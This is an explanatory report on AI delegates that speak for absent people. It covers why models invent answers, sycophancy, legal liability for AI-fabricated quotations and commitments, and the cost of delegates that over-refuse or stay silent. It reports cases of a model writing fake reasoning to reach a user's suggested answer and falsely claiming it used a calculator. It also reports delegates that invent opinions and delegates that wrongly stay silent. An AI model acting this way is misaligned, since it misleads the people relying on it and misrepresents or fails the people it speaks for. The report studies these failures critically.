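Nguyen and colleagues traced this to the order in which parts of the model act. Parts that promote answering are concentrated in the earlier layers, while many that promote declining come later and are often too weak to reverse the result. When the researchers amplified the first group strongly enough, the models almost never declined. When they amplified the second group a thousandfold, the models still answered some unanswerable questions. These models therefore invented answers partly because they failed to act on information they already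 had.

### Does playing a role make it worse?

A system speaking as Dana has a reason to answer that an ordinary assistant lacks. Dana would normally know Dana's own opinion, so "I don't know what I think about June" would sound out of character. This is a plausible reason for a model to invent an opinion, but the best-known role-play experiments instead measure whether a model keeps to the limits of what its character knows.

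*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) uses scenes in which a character misses part of what happens. In one, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a companion asks a character who speaks no Spanish what they said. The model playing the character can translate the Spanish, but it also sees a scene description that lists the languages the character knows. A faithful reply would be that the character didn't understand.

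To separate replies that used the hidden fact from lucky guesses, Zhang made a second version of each scene with a different object in a different place. The score is the share of replies that name the fact hidden in their own scene, minus the share that name the fact from the other version. If 70% of replies named the right fact and 3% named the other one, the score would be 67 points.

Eleven open-weight models averaged 66.7 points when the character couldn't understand the speech and 72.2 when the character couldn't hear it. When Zhang asked the models separately what the character could understand, ten answered correctly in at least 87% of the scenes. The score was 68.4 in only the scenes where a model had answered this correctly, so misreading the scene doesn't explain the result.

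Five of the six proprietary models did much better, scoring 9 points or less in the main tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 26 when the description listed only the character's languages, but 3 with more reasoning effort. Good results could also depend on the format, as Gemma-4-31B's score on speech the character couldn't hear rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data.

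Role-play may not be the main cause of these leaks. When Zhang asked the open-weight models to write the character's line as the scene's author, they scored only about 6 points lower than when they spoke as the character. Zhang suggests the models may be continuing the scene the way fiction does, where readers often learn things a character misses.

*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with knowledge that comes from training. Models played 40 real and fictional characters and answered questions about things those characters couldn't know. Historical figures got questions about modern things, and characters also got questions about people or other named things from outside their own story or era. Overall, GPT-5.5 correctly denied knowing about such things 86.9% of the time. But when the questions about the same things were multiple-choice, it chose "I cannot answer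 that question" only 45.2% of the time. The gap between recognising a limit and keeping to it was wider for characters from English-speaking countries and Spain than for Korean and Indonesian ones, which fits the idea that a model is worse at holding back when it has learned more about the subject.

Both studies concern facts that the model has but the character doesn't. In a gap, nobody has given the model the fact. Zhang's score also subtracts guesses, so by design it removes most invented answers.

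A delegate can still commit both failures at once. Suppose Dana's assistant can also read a message, which Dana hasn't seen, about a client who may cancel the project. If a supplier asks how Dana feels about the project and the assistant replies that Dana is worried about a cancellation, it has invented the worry from real news. The digital twins that almost always gave the correct number of African countries made the same kind of mistake by presenting the model's knowledge as the person's.

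To test role pressure directly, researchers could ask a model the same open question twice, once when it is speaking as Dana and once when it is reporting on Dana, and count the invented details in each answer. Neither Zhang nor Han and colleagues ran that comparison.

### Leading questions and the wish to please

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* attributes it to fine-tuning on human feedback. A sycophantic model could fill a gap with the answer the user seems to expect.

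Lindsey and colleagues saw this happen when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly. When the user suggested an answer, the model worked backwards from it to write steps that led to it. In another example, where the user didn't suggest an answer, the model apparently guessed, and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The model invented an answer in both cases, though the suggestion seems to have affected which one.

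The form of a question matters too. In Zhang's scenes, the open-weight models scored 82 points when the companion asked what the others had said, but 53 when asked only whether the character had caught it. The first question presupposes that the character has something to report. These scores measure leaks of a hidden fact, so they don't show that such questions also increase invention.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tests hidden assumptions more directly. It presented false versions of 25 facts to Minerva-7B, a small language model, wording each in five ways. When a question about something else contained the falsehood as an assumption, such as a question about the population of "London, capital of France", the model went along with it in 18 of 25 cases. It did so in 3 cases when the prompt stated the falsehood as a premise and then asked for the truth, and in 1 case when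 the prompt used a leading question. The facts were the same in every version, so the wording must account for the difference. But the test covered one small model and general knowledge, and larger models may be better at catching such errors.

If the same pattern holds for delegates, "Dana is happy with June, isn't she?" is the safer question because it is directly about the missing fact. "Now that Dana has agreed to June, which week suits her best?" is riskier because it draws the assistant's attention to the choice of week, and any week the assistant offers confirms an agreement Dana never made. A supplier who had misunderstood an earlier call could ask the second question in good faith.

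## What harm does an invented statement do, and when is it unlawful?

Suppose Dana's assistant tells the supplier that Dana accepts June. Dana returns from leave to a promise Dana never made, the supplier may have hired staff to meet it, and Dana's colleagues may have to drop other work. None of them can sue just because the assistant invented the statement. A court will ask whether it damaged a reputation, exploited a name, misused personal data or created a binding commitment, and each of these claims has its own conditions. Judges have applied few of them to AI so far. Of the American defamation suits described below, only one has reached a judgment based on evidence.

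### Who bears the harm

An invented quotation can damage a person's reputation even when it comes with praise. In *AI Hallucinated Me. If You Are a Writer, It May Hallucinate You*, Sableman (2026), a libel lawyer, describes being called a nationally recognised expert in an article that then invented a quotation from Sableman about what publishers must check before they print. The quotation misstated the law, and what looked like a link to its source led nowhere. Sableman concluded that an AI program had written the article to attract clicks and had made up the quotation to fit the article's mistaken argument. A potential client who read it would have thought that Sableman didn't know the basic rules of the field.

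On 14 April 2026, The New York Times published an invented quotation in which Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, called politicians who had changed parties "turncoats". An AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as his words. The paper corrected the article on 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. In a note reprinted in CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026), the editors faulted the reporter for not checking what the tool returned. A reader seems to have caught the mistake before any editor did, questioning the quotation on social media the day after publication, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*.

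Ars Technica, a technology news site, had retracted an article for a similar failure that February. The article quoted Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a software library, in words he had never written. The reporter said he had used AI tools to extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog and ended up with paraphrases. In both cases the paraphrase may have been close to what the person thought, but readers could still hold the person to words they had not chosen.

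Some people lose control over more than their wording. In February 2026 the news agency AFP reported on MoltMatch, a dating site where AI agents create profiles and look for matches on people's behalf. Jack Luo, a student in California, let an agent explore websites built for agents and then found that it had made him a dating profile. Luo said the profile did not show who he was. AFP also found a profile that used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent.

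In April 2023, the cover of the German magazine Die Aktuelle advertised the first interview with Michael Schumacher, the racing driver, who has not appeared in public since a skiing accident in 2013. A chatbot had produced the answers, including remarks about Schumacher's health and family. The publisher apologised and dismissed the editor, and the family later received €200,000 in compensation.

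Grammarly's "Expert Review" gave users comments on their writing under the names of well-known authors and journalists, some living and some dead. These people had not given the advice, and the company had not asked them. Grammarly included a notice that the names did not imply any endorsement. After protests in March 2026, the company switched the feature off, and the journalist Julia Angwin filed a class action against the company. Angwin's objection would apply even if the advice were good, because editors are paid for their judgment.

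An invented statement harms the audience when they believe it and act on it. In a case discussed below, a customer cancelled a $150,000 contract with a solar company because Google's AI had reported a nonexistent lawsuit against the company. This harmed the customer as well as the company, because the customer gave up a contractor for no good reason.

An invented statement can also harm third parties. The newspaper publisher McClatchy uses an AI tool to rewrite its reporters' stories for different readers. CJR reports that in one rewritten story, about sexual assault allegations against a politician, a sentence mixed up the experiences of several women. The error misrepresented the women and could have been unfair to the accused. Reporters had reviewed the story and missed it. If Dana's assistant told the supplier that Dana suspected a subcontractor of padding its invoices, the subcontractor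 could be harmed more than Dana.

### When an invention is defamatory

Defamation is the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a ruling by a Delaware judge, lists five elements that a plaintiff must establish there:

1. The statement is defamatory in character.
2. The defendant published it to a third party.
3. It refers to the plaintiff.
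4. The third party would understand it as defamatory.
5. It caused injury.

Sending a statement to one supplier in a single email is enough to publish it. If an assistant invents something about its user and shows it only to that user, the statement hasn't been published.

The plaintiff must also prove fault. Under American law, a public figure, such as a politician or celebrity, must show "actual malice", which means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The evidence must be clear and convincing, and if the defendant is a company, it must concern the people responsible for the publication. A private person usually needs to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Masnick and Dark Helmet report in *actual malice* that in mid-2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case that sought to overturn the actual malice standard.

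An AI system can defame a person by making a false statement about them, such as "Dana takes bribes from suppliers". It can also defame them by attributing to them a statement they never made, such as "I expect a gift from every supplier", signed "Dana". The second statement accuses nobody, but readers will think less of Dana because Dana appears to have written it.

The leading American case on invented quotations is *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1991. The journalist Janet Malcolm had recorded more than forty hours of interviews with Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst. Her articles quoted him as saying things that were not on the tapes, including that he was an "intellectual gigolo". The Court explained that a made-up quotation can hurt a speaker by attributing a damaging factual claim to them, such as a confession to a crime. It can also hurt them through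 its tone, or because apparently having said such a thing suggests a bad character.

The Court held that deliberately altering a quotation amounts to knowing falsity only if the change materially alters the meaning, since journalists often tidy up what people say. But it rejected the lower court's more lenient rule, which would have protected a quotation that was a rational interpretation of what the speaker had said, because readers take quotation marks to mean that they are getting the speaker's words rather than the writer's reading of them. Masson could therefore take the case to trial, though a jury found for Malcolm in 1994.

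The rejected rule matters for AI because a language model filling a gap tends to produce a rational interpretation. Under *Masson*, a reasonable guess is no defence if the invented sentence changes the meaning and the other elements are present. A first-person email with Dana's name at the bottom affects a reader in much the same way as quotation marks.

Most defamation claims over invented quotations would still fail under American law. Poilievre would probably lose such a claim, because being falsely quoted using a harsh word about defectors does little harm to a party leader's reputation, and a reporter's failure to check does not by itself amount to actual malice. Sableman's position was stronger because the false quotation made him, a lawyer, look incompetent at law.

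### The lawsuits over AI inventions

Mark Walters, a radio host, brought the only case that has reached a judgment on the evidence. *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (Brown and Hummel, 2024) recounts that a ChatGPT user researching a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, received a reply suggesting that Walters had embezzled money from the group. A Georgia judge let the case proceed in January 2024 but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.

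The user, a journalist, had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and did not believe the reply. The judge found that a reasonable reader who had seen those warnings would not have taken it as fact. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it made things up. That general knowledge did not establish actual malice, because Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular reply would probably be false. Walters also failed to prove negligence, because he offered no evidence of what a more careful developer would have done.

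Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 statements that its AI tools produced between August and October 2025. The statements linked him to sexual assault, a criminal record and the 2021 riot at the US Capitol, and Google does not contend that they are true. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage, Delaware requires only that a claim be possible, so the ruling does not decide whether Google defamed Starbuck.

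Some of Starbuck's allegations rest on output that he says came from Google's AI. According to that output, the AI gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and was deliberately biased against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he describes as a habitual source of falsehoods. Adams accepted that the output might be accurate on both points and left them for the parties to investigate. The investigation may find that it is inaccurate. Sun and colleagues found that models are unreliable at reporting how much they have made up, even when given the text, and a chatbot would need access to Google's usage records to count the people who saw a false statement.

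Starbuck's complaints to Google could matter more. Google's legal department received his letters dated 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. If those letters identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have stopped them, Google's inaction would be evidence of actual malice. Walters had no comparable evidence. The operator of a delegate would face a similar risk if the represented person complained about an invented view and the delegate kept repeating it.

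Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have a stronger case. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Customers had read in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, that the state attorney general had sued the company. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* explains that the attorney general had sued other solar businesses instead. Wolf River's complaint states that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim.

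The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) points out that Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and can point to specific lost sales. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court because Google had moved it to federal court too late. The ruling did not decide whether Google was at fault.

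A US law, Section 230, usually protects websites from liability for what their users post. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer argue that this protection does not cover content an AI generates. If they are right, a company whose delegate invents a statement could not defend itself by comparing the delegate to a user who posted something false.

### Does a warning protect the company?

Google has argued that its warnings defeat such claims. James Keene, an author, is suing Google in a federal court in Illinois over AI Overviews that described him as serving a life sentence for murder. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that in a January 2026 brief to that court, Google stated that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as conveying facts. In September 2026 the judge let part of Keene's case proceed and treated whether a warning had appeared at all as a disputed fact, according to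 Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Adams also declined to consider Google's warnings in Starbuck's case until there was evidence of who had seen them and what they contained.

By contrast, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google in May 2026 after AI Overviews falsely linked two publishers to subscription scams. The court rejected Google's argument that users should check the results themselves, according to *German ruling declares Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews*. It classified the overviews as Google's own content, so Google could not rely on the legal protections for search engines (judgment, LG München I, 2026). PPC Land reports that the overview had combined material from several websites into an account that none of them contained. A search made after the publishers sent Google a legal warning still produced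 a similar answer. Google plans to appeal.

The German and American results differ partly because the plaintiffs sought different remedies. The Munich publishers wanted a court order making Google stop, which German law allows without proof that the defendant was at fault. Walters wanted damages, so he had to prove fault.

A warning works best when the statement's only reader sees the warning, has reason to doubt the statement and can check it, as was true of the user in Walters's case. It helps much less once someone passes the statement on to others. Readers of the printed New York Times article saw only a quotation, whatever notice came with the AI tool. Similarly, someone who receives an email from Dana's address won't see the assistant's warning if it appears only on a settings page that Dana's employer can see.

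General warnings also don't show readers which sentence is doubtful. "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to a deadline that Dana confirmed in writing and to one the assistant made up. Labelling the specific guess as an inference leaves less room for a false belief to form. A warning can also come too late. Die Aktuelle said on its cover that the interview sounded deceptively real and revealed inside that the answers came from an AI, but by then it had used Schumacher's name to sell the magazine.

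It is also awkward for an operator to argue that nobody should have relied on a delegate it offered so that people could deal with it in someone's absence. Willison's *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”* quotes Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. They compare a company that publishes AI summaries to one that hires human writers, which would be liable for the writers' errors.

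### Claims that do not depend on reputation

Many American states allow a claim for false light, which protects people against highly offensive misrepresentation. The plaintiff doesn't have to show damage to reputation, so the claim could cover a sympathetic interview that someone never gave. But the defendant must have known the statement was false or been reckless about whether it was true. They must also have spread it widely, so an email to one supplier would not qualify. Some states, including New York and Minnesota, do not recognise the claim.

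The right of publicity protects a person's name, image and sometimes voice from unauthorised commercial use. Angwin's suit against Grammarly's owner relies on such laws. David Greene, a former radio host, is suing Google over an AI voice in NotebookLM, a tool that turns documents into podcast-style conversations. Greene says the voice imitates his, while Google says it hired an actor. In October 2026 a California judge rejected Google's attempt to end the case at the outset (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). These claims fit products that sell a person's identity, but they apply poorly to Dana's assistant because Dana's name on a work email doesn't advertise anything, and the employer may well have had permission to use it.

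German law deals more directly with false quotations, through a general right of personality. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld damages for Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, after a magazine printed an interview she had never given. In 1980 it ruled for the novelist Heinrich Böll, whom a television commentator had misquoted. The judges reasoned that a false quotation turns a person into a witness against themselves. They also held that a critic who interprets an ambiguous remark must make clear that they are interpreting it. For a delegate in Germany, this rule comes close to a legal duty to label inferences.

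European data protection law covers errors about people even when they damage nobody's reputation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is wrong, and people can demand a correction. When the same website published a second invented quotation, Sableman's firm invoked the equivalent rights under British law, and the publisher removed it. This quotation was closer to Sableman's real views, which would have made a defamation claim harder.

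The accuracy rule is harder to apply to a model that generates a different answer each time. In March 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of his children. The reply mixed the invented crime with true details, such as Holmen's home town. OpenAI can block such an answer, but it may have no stored sentence to correct. A delegate with a memory file is easier to fix, because the person can ask the operator to delete a false entry.

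These rules allow guesses about people if the organisation handles them properly. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, advises organisations to record AI inferences as statistically informed guesses rather than facts, and to note where the data came from. A memory file would follow that advice if it marked "Dana probably prefers early deadlines" as an inference from two emails, rather than listing the preference as a fact.

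### The legal position of the dead

American and English law do not recognize defamation of the dead, because courts treat reputation as a personal interest that ends at death. Relatives can sue for defamation only if the statement also defames them. If a memorial bot invented a confession that the dead man and his brother had defrauded their business partners, the brother might have a claim, but the dead man's estate would not.

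In some places, the right of publicity outlasts death. California protects a dead personality's name, voice and likeness from unauthorized commercial use for 70 years. New York does so for 40 years and has separate rules for digital replicas of dead performers. Britain has no such right. The California and New York laws mainly protect people whose identities had commercial value, and would rarely apply to a bot that a family builds for its own use from an ordinary person's messages. They also don't settle what a dead person may appear to say in court, as in *State v. Horcasitas*, an Arizona case in which a victim's family played an AI video of him at the sentencing.

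The GDPR covers only the living, but it lets member states make their own rules for the dead. Denmark extends protection for ten years after death. German courts recognise a limited right of personality after death, which relatives can use against serious distortions of a person's life, and disparaging the memory of the dead is a crime in Germany. In most other places, nobody can sue over an invented opinion attributed to a dead person.

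### When the AI's word binds someone

An invented acceptance can create a contract even if it damages no one's reputation. In agency law, an agent with actual authority binds the principal, the person or company it acts for, because the principal has given permission. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent without permission can still bind the principal if the other party reasonably believes the agent has permission and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. The agent's own assurance is not enough. These rules protect the other party and are separate from the duties the agent owes the principal.

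Dana's employer set up the assistant, connected it to Dana's address and let it answer suppliers. If the assistant had already confirmed three deadlines and the employer had kept to all of them, the supplier would have good reason to think the assistant could confirm June. If it had only sent notices of Dana's absence, that belief would be much harder to defend. None of the 400 emails supports the answer, but this doesn't affect apparent authority because the supplier can't see them.

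The employer would normally be the party at risk, because the project belongs to the company. Dana would probably owe the supplier nothing personally but would have to deal with the consequences. A self-employed person with the same assistant would be the principal and could be personally bound. Dana's employer could also lose the chance to back out if it learned of the promise and let the supplier start work without objecting, because a principal can approve an unauthorised act afterwards by its conduct.

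Software is not a legal person, so it cannot be an agent, but this gives little legal protection to the company that uses it. Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform law under which automated systems can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld cryptocurrency trades that two automated systems had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether there had been a mistake, the court examined what the programmer knew when writing the software, because the programs had no knowledge of their own.

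Companies can also be liable for an invented answer without any new contract. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, but another page on the site stated the opposite. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate Moffatt for negligent misrepresentation. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another.

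A specific limit protects the principal better than a general warning. If the assistant stated in every email that it could not accept deadlines, the supplier could not reasonably treat its "yes" as an agreement. Writing "Dana hasn't commented on June, but my guess is yes" should have the same effect, because the supplier would then know that Dana has not decided.

### Harms that no claim reaches

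The law offers little remedy when an AI invents a respectable opinion that the person doesn't hold. If Dana disliked the supplier's proposal and Dana's assistant told the supplier "I loved your proposal", Dana might be annoyed but would have no claim under American law. The same is true if an agent on Habermolt enters a moderate view on taxation for a user who holds a different moderate view. In Europe the user could demand a correction, but only after noticing the invented opinion.

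An invented statement that happens to be true also falls outside defamation. If the assistant invented Dana's acceptance and Dana turned out to agree, the report that Dana was willing would be true in substance. Dana would still have lost the chance to decide, to bargain or to raise the subject at a better time. This kind of loss may be more common than damage to reputation, since a delegate's inventions tend to be plausible.

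People seldom have a legal claim simply because somebody misled them. Readers of the New York Times who believed the Poilievre quotation could not sue over that false belief. Moffatt had a claim because the airline owed him a duty of care as its customer and he lost money by relying on its answer. The supplier might also have a claim if it hired staff for June, but a colleague who merely formed a wrong opinion of Dana would not.

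Some harms fall on groups, and no individual can prove a loss. In Peng and colleagues' study, digital twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes. If a city used such twins to decide which bus routes to cut, it could misjudge what poorer residents wanted. A resident could perhaps demand that their own twin's answers be corrected, but those errors alone might not have changed the city's decision.

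## What does it cost to refuse or stay silent?

A delegate that never invents anything can still fail the person it represents by staying silent. Suppose Dana's team meets during the leave to choose a supplier, and Dana's assistant attends as a delegate. One of the 400 emails warns that the cheapest bidder delivered late on two earlier projects. If the assistant says nothing, the team may pick that bidder without a warning it needed, and Dana will have had no say in the decision.

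The case against caution is that an absent person loses influence whenever their AI delegate holds back, that others may take its silence for agreement, and that people will stop using a delegate that keeps declining to answer. Experiments show clearly that delegates miss chances to speak, and give some reason to think this reduces the person's influence. The evidence for the other two claims is indirect.

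### How often delegates miss their turn

*MEETING DELEGATE* (Hu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured wrongful speech and wrongful silence in the same test. The researchers cut off transcripts of 61 project meetings at chosen points, and a model acting as one participant's delegate then had to respond or stay silent. In 846 cases the real participant had spoken next, so silence counted as a miss. In another 294 the researchers had the model represent someone who had no part in that exchange, so the correct choice was silence.

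GPT-4 had used what each person said in the meeting to compile a list of points that person wanted to raise or could share. Each delegate had its person's list, so it usually had something to say, and most misses were closer to over-refusal than to caution about a gap.

| Model | Silent when the person had spoken | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Openings where it made at least one of the person's points |
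|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.2% | 18.3% | about 37% |
| GPT-4 | 31.1% | 18.4% | about 45% |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 26.4% | about 52% |
| Llama3-70B | 3.8% | 63.0% | about 57% |

The last column multiplies how often a model responded by how often its responses contained something the person went on to say. For GPT-4o, that is 0.773 × 0.673, or about 0.52. Llama3-70B could handle only the shorter transcripts, so its figures aren't strictly comparable.

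Llama3-70B rarely missed a chance to speak, but it also spoke in most of the cases that called for silence. Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to stay silent when it should have spoken. This caution brought little benefit, since GPT-4 stayed silent just as reliably when it should have and missed fewer chances to speak.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the pattern of misses is more useful. GPT-4o responded 94% of the time when someone addressed the person by name, 72% when the cue was implicit, and 61% when the person had interrupted other people's discussion. Dana's warning about late deliveries belongs in the last group, because nobody at the meeting knows to ask for it. A delegate can also miss a direct question. GPT-4o's response rate fell from 94% to 68% when a similar-sounding word replaced the person's name, as transcription software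 might turn "Jisen" into "Jason".

The talkative models didn't invent much more than the cautious ones. Only about 5% of each model's points had no basis in its notes or the transcript. They more often made irrelevant points or repeated what others had already said.

Khan, Kirstein and colleagues (2026), in *Speak for Me*, tried to reduce missed openings by making silence an explicit choice. Their system, CAPA, works through these steps at each turn:

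1. It updates a short summary of the meeting, including the topic, open questions, each participant's position, the points already covered and whose turn it is to speak.
2. It compares this summary with a briefing on what the absent person might contribute, and chooses to speak or stay silent.
3. If it chooses to speak, it commits to one specific point before it writes the sentence.
4. It then checks its choice against what happens next in the meeting and corrects the summary.

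The researchers tested CAPA on 137 recorded meetings in which four people played a team designing a remote control. They built each person's profile from the first 60% of a meeting and used the rest for testing, at 1,126 moments when the person had contributed an idea. A simpler delegate, which worked directly from the transcript, stayed silent at 51.4% of these moments and made the person's point at 26.1%. CAPA stayed silent at 2.5% and made the point at 52.2%. In one meeting, the group asked whether there were lights beneath the buttons. The simpler delegate stayed silent, while CAPA suggested putting lights around or inside the buttons, as the real participant did next.

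CAPA's rate of unsupported content was 0.6%, compared with 1.5% for the simpler delegate. This is good evidence that a delegate can speak up more without inventing more, at least when it has a briefing to draw on. But CAPA spoke without earning credit at 45.3% of the moments, because its point was incomplete, late, off topic or different from the one the person made. Some of those different points came from the briefing, and the person might have been happy with them.

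The test also favours talkative delegates. The person had something to say at every test moment, so a delegate that always spoke would have missed none of them. Khan and colleagues didn't include cases like the 294 in which Hu and colleagues expected silence, so Khan's results don't show how often CAPA would speak when the person would have stayed silent.

### What the absent person loses

In *I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent* (Bai, Grønbæk and colleagues, 2025), 15 pairs met in virtual reality to plan a weekend with a fictional friend, Lee, who had sent an animated stand-in. A researcher controlled the stand-in, which had prepared answers about the place, the activity and the food, and promised a later reply to any other question. Fourteen of the 15 pairs took Lee's preferences into account. One participant said that when someone can't attend a meeting, "we just ignore them".

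That result is weaker than it looks, because the instructions asked the pairs to consider all three people's preferences and no pair did the task without a stand-in. A second study is more informative about the drawbacks of deferring. Fifteen new participants watched the recordings from Lee's position and could add their own replies. Several felt that these replies came too late to matter. One said they weren't good at swimming, but the group still chose a beach. Deferring a question preserves the person's influence only if the group waits for their answer.

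Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, measured influence directly. In 5,947 simulated deliberations, AI agents representing simulated people divided a budget among four priorities. The influence score was:

influence = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the person's budget and the group's)

If a person wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settled on 30, 30, 20 and 20, the differences add up to 20, so the score is 90. Agents had more influence when they were told to write longer messages (within a range of about 5 to 100 words) and when they stated their person's preferences in numbers.

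Every agent sent a message in every round, so the experiment didn't test silence. But if a brief agent has less influence than a wordy one, an agent that says nothing probably has even less. The result also gives operators a bad incentive, because if specific claims have more influence, a delegate that fills a gap with a made-up figure may serve its person's interests better than one that admits it doesn't have one.

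Leaving a written note may not be enough either. In *Can You Say This for Me?*, Shen, McMahan and colleagues (2026) tested a virtual character that sits at the table and voices points that people in the room have privately chosen and confirmed. Of 16 participants, eight used it to raise a point they hadn't said aloud, and three used an anonymous text board that way. Three of the character's points led to extended group discussion, but none of the posts on the board did. These numbers are tiny, and the users were present but hesitant to speak, not absent. Still, the study suggests that Dana's delegate should read out the warning about late deliveries instead of attaching the email to the minutes.

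### People who depend on a device to speak

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers the devices and methods that people with speech disabilities use to communicate. Many users type a message for the device to speak. *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2024) reports that AAC users typically produce 12 to 18 words a minute, while other speakers produce 125 to 185. At 15 words a minute, a 15-word reply takes a minute, during which someone else could say 150 words. Some people are much slower. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) gives two words a minute as an example and notes that the conversation often moves on before the user can contribute.

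For these users, a system that declines to complete a phrase can leave them unheard. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) used a model to expand heavily abbreviated text into full phrases, which in simulations saved 57% more physical actions than an ordinary predictive keyboard. In *Why So Serious?*, five AAC users tried tools for making jokes during a conversation, and they were willing to give up some control over the wording to get the joke in on time. They might want more control when describing symptoms to a doctor.

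The most detailed account of the opposite risk comes from a single user. In *I, Robot?*, Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2025) trained a model on seven months of the lead author's messages, and he then used it in daily life for three months. He accepted at least part of a suggestion in 153 of 6,564 messages (2.3%). The suggestions helped most when he was explaining his research. During two rushed hours at an airport, he rejected all 130 suggestions because they got in his way, and it would have been better for the model to stay silent.

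Some suggestions also changed what he said. When he was describing a study, the model suggested adding that its author had "later analyzed the themes in the responses". He hadn't planned to say this, but he accepted it because it was accurate. He usually shows people his screen as he types, and they sometimes mistook a suggestion for his own words before he had accepted it. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

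He types quickly on an ordinary phone keyboard, so he can ignore a bad suggestion and carry on. For someone who types with eye movements, correcting an error takes far more effort. Frisch and colleagues expect that tired users may accept longer predictions more readily. If so, the people who gain most from completions are the least able to correct them. Nobody has yet tested this with AAC users.

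Filtering a system's training data can also act as a refusal. Weinberg and colleagues removed 269 messages that a toxicity filter had flagged, partly because the lead author didn't trust the model to swear or use dark humour at the right moment. He could still type such things himself. But if a manufacturer imposed the same filter on someone who relies on completions for most of their speech, that person would find it much harder to say some of the things they normally say.

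### How an audience takes a refusal

Suppose the chair of Dana's meeting says, "Unless anyone objects, we'll go with June." If the delegate stays silent, that will probably count as a yes. None of the meeting studies asked attendees how they interpreted a silent delegate, but a procedure can give silence a meaning regardless of how people interpret it. Habermolt, for example, counts absent users as neutral on new statements. Similarly, an employer that knowingly lets work begin on an unauthorised promise may be bound by it. Dana's delegate could prevent the misunderstanding by saying, "Dana hasn't said anything about June, so please don't count this as agreement."

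An open refusal may still reduce an audience's trust in the stand-in. In Bai and colleagues' first study, participants who watched recordings of their own meetings noticed that they had ignored the stand-in and looked dissatisfied when it gave no suitable answer. One wanted to check its answers with the absent person afterwards. But when participants considered being represented themselves, some wanted the stand-in to promise a later reply whenever it was unsure, or to consult them before any important decision. Deferring an answer mostly protects the person represented, at the audience's inconvenience.

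The stand-in always deferred in much the same way, so we can't learn from the study whether "my guess is yes" earns more trust than "I'll get back to you". To find out, researchers would have to give different groups the same answer with and without a label, and measure how often people relied on it when it was right and when it was wrong. Average trust alone would be a poor measure, because a label can be useful by lowering trust. Dana hasn't agreed to June, for example, so a label should make the supplier less sure of it.

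There is no direct evidence that people abandon delegates that decline too often, but attendees adjust to what a stand-in can handle. One participant greeted Lee's stand-in, got no adequate reply and switched to questions about the task. Some pairs talked between themselves and asked for Lee's opinion only at the end. If Dana's colleagues stopped consulting the delegate, one of them might announce that Dana would be fine with June. That would also be a guess, and the colleague might not label it as one or refer to the record.

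People may put up with a system that is rarely useful if it takes little effort to use. Weinberg used almost none of the model's suggestions, yet he rated its helpfulness 3.6 out of 5 on average and kept using it throughout the three-month study. He had helped build it, so other users might be less patient.

### Comparing the two harms

An invented statement is easier to catch afterward than an omission. Dana can read "Dana accepts June" in the minutes and object, but to discover that the delegate should have mentioned the late deliveries, Dana would have to read the whole transcript and remember the email. During the meeting, though, attendees can't easily tell an invented answer from a real one, while they can all hear a delegate say that it has no answer. An announced refusal is therefore much less dangerous than an unexplained silence, and the missed openings that Hu's and Khan's teams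 counted were silences.

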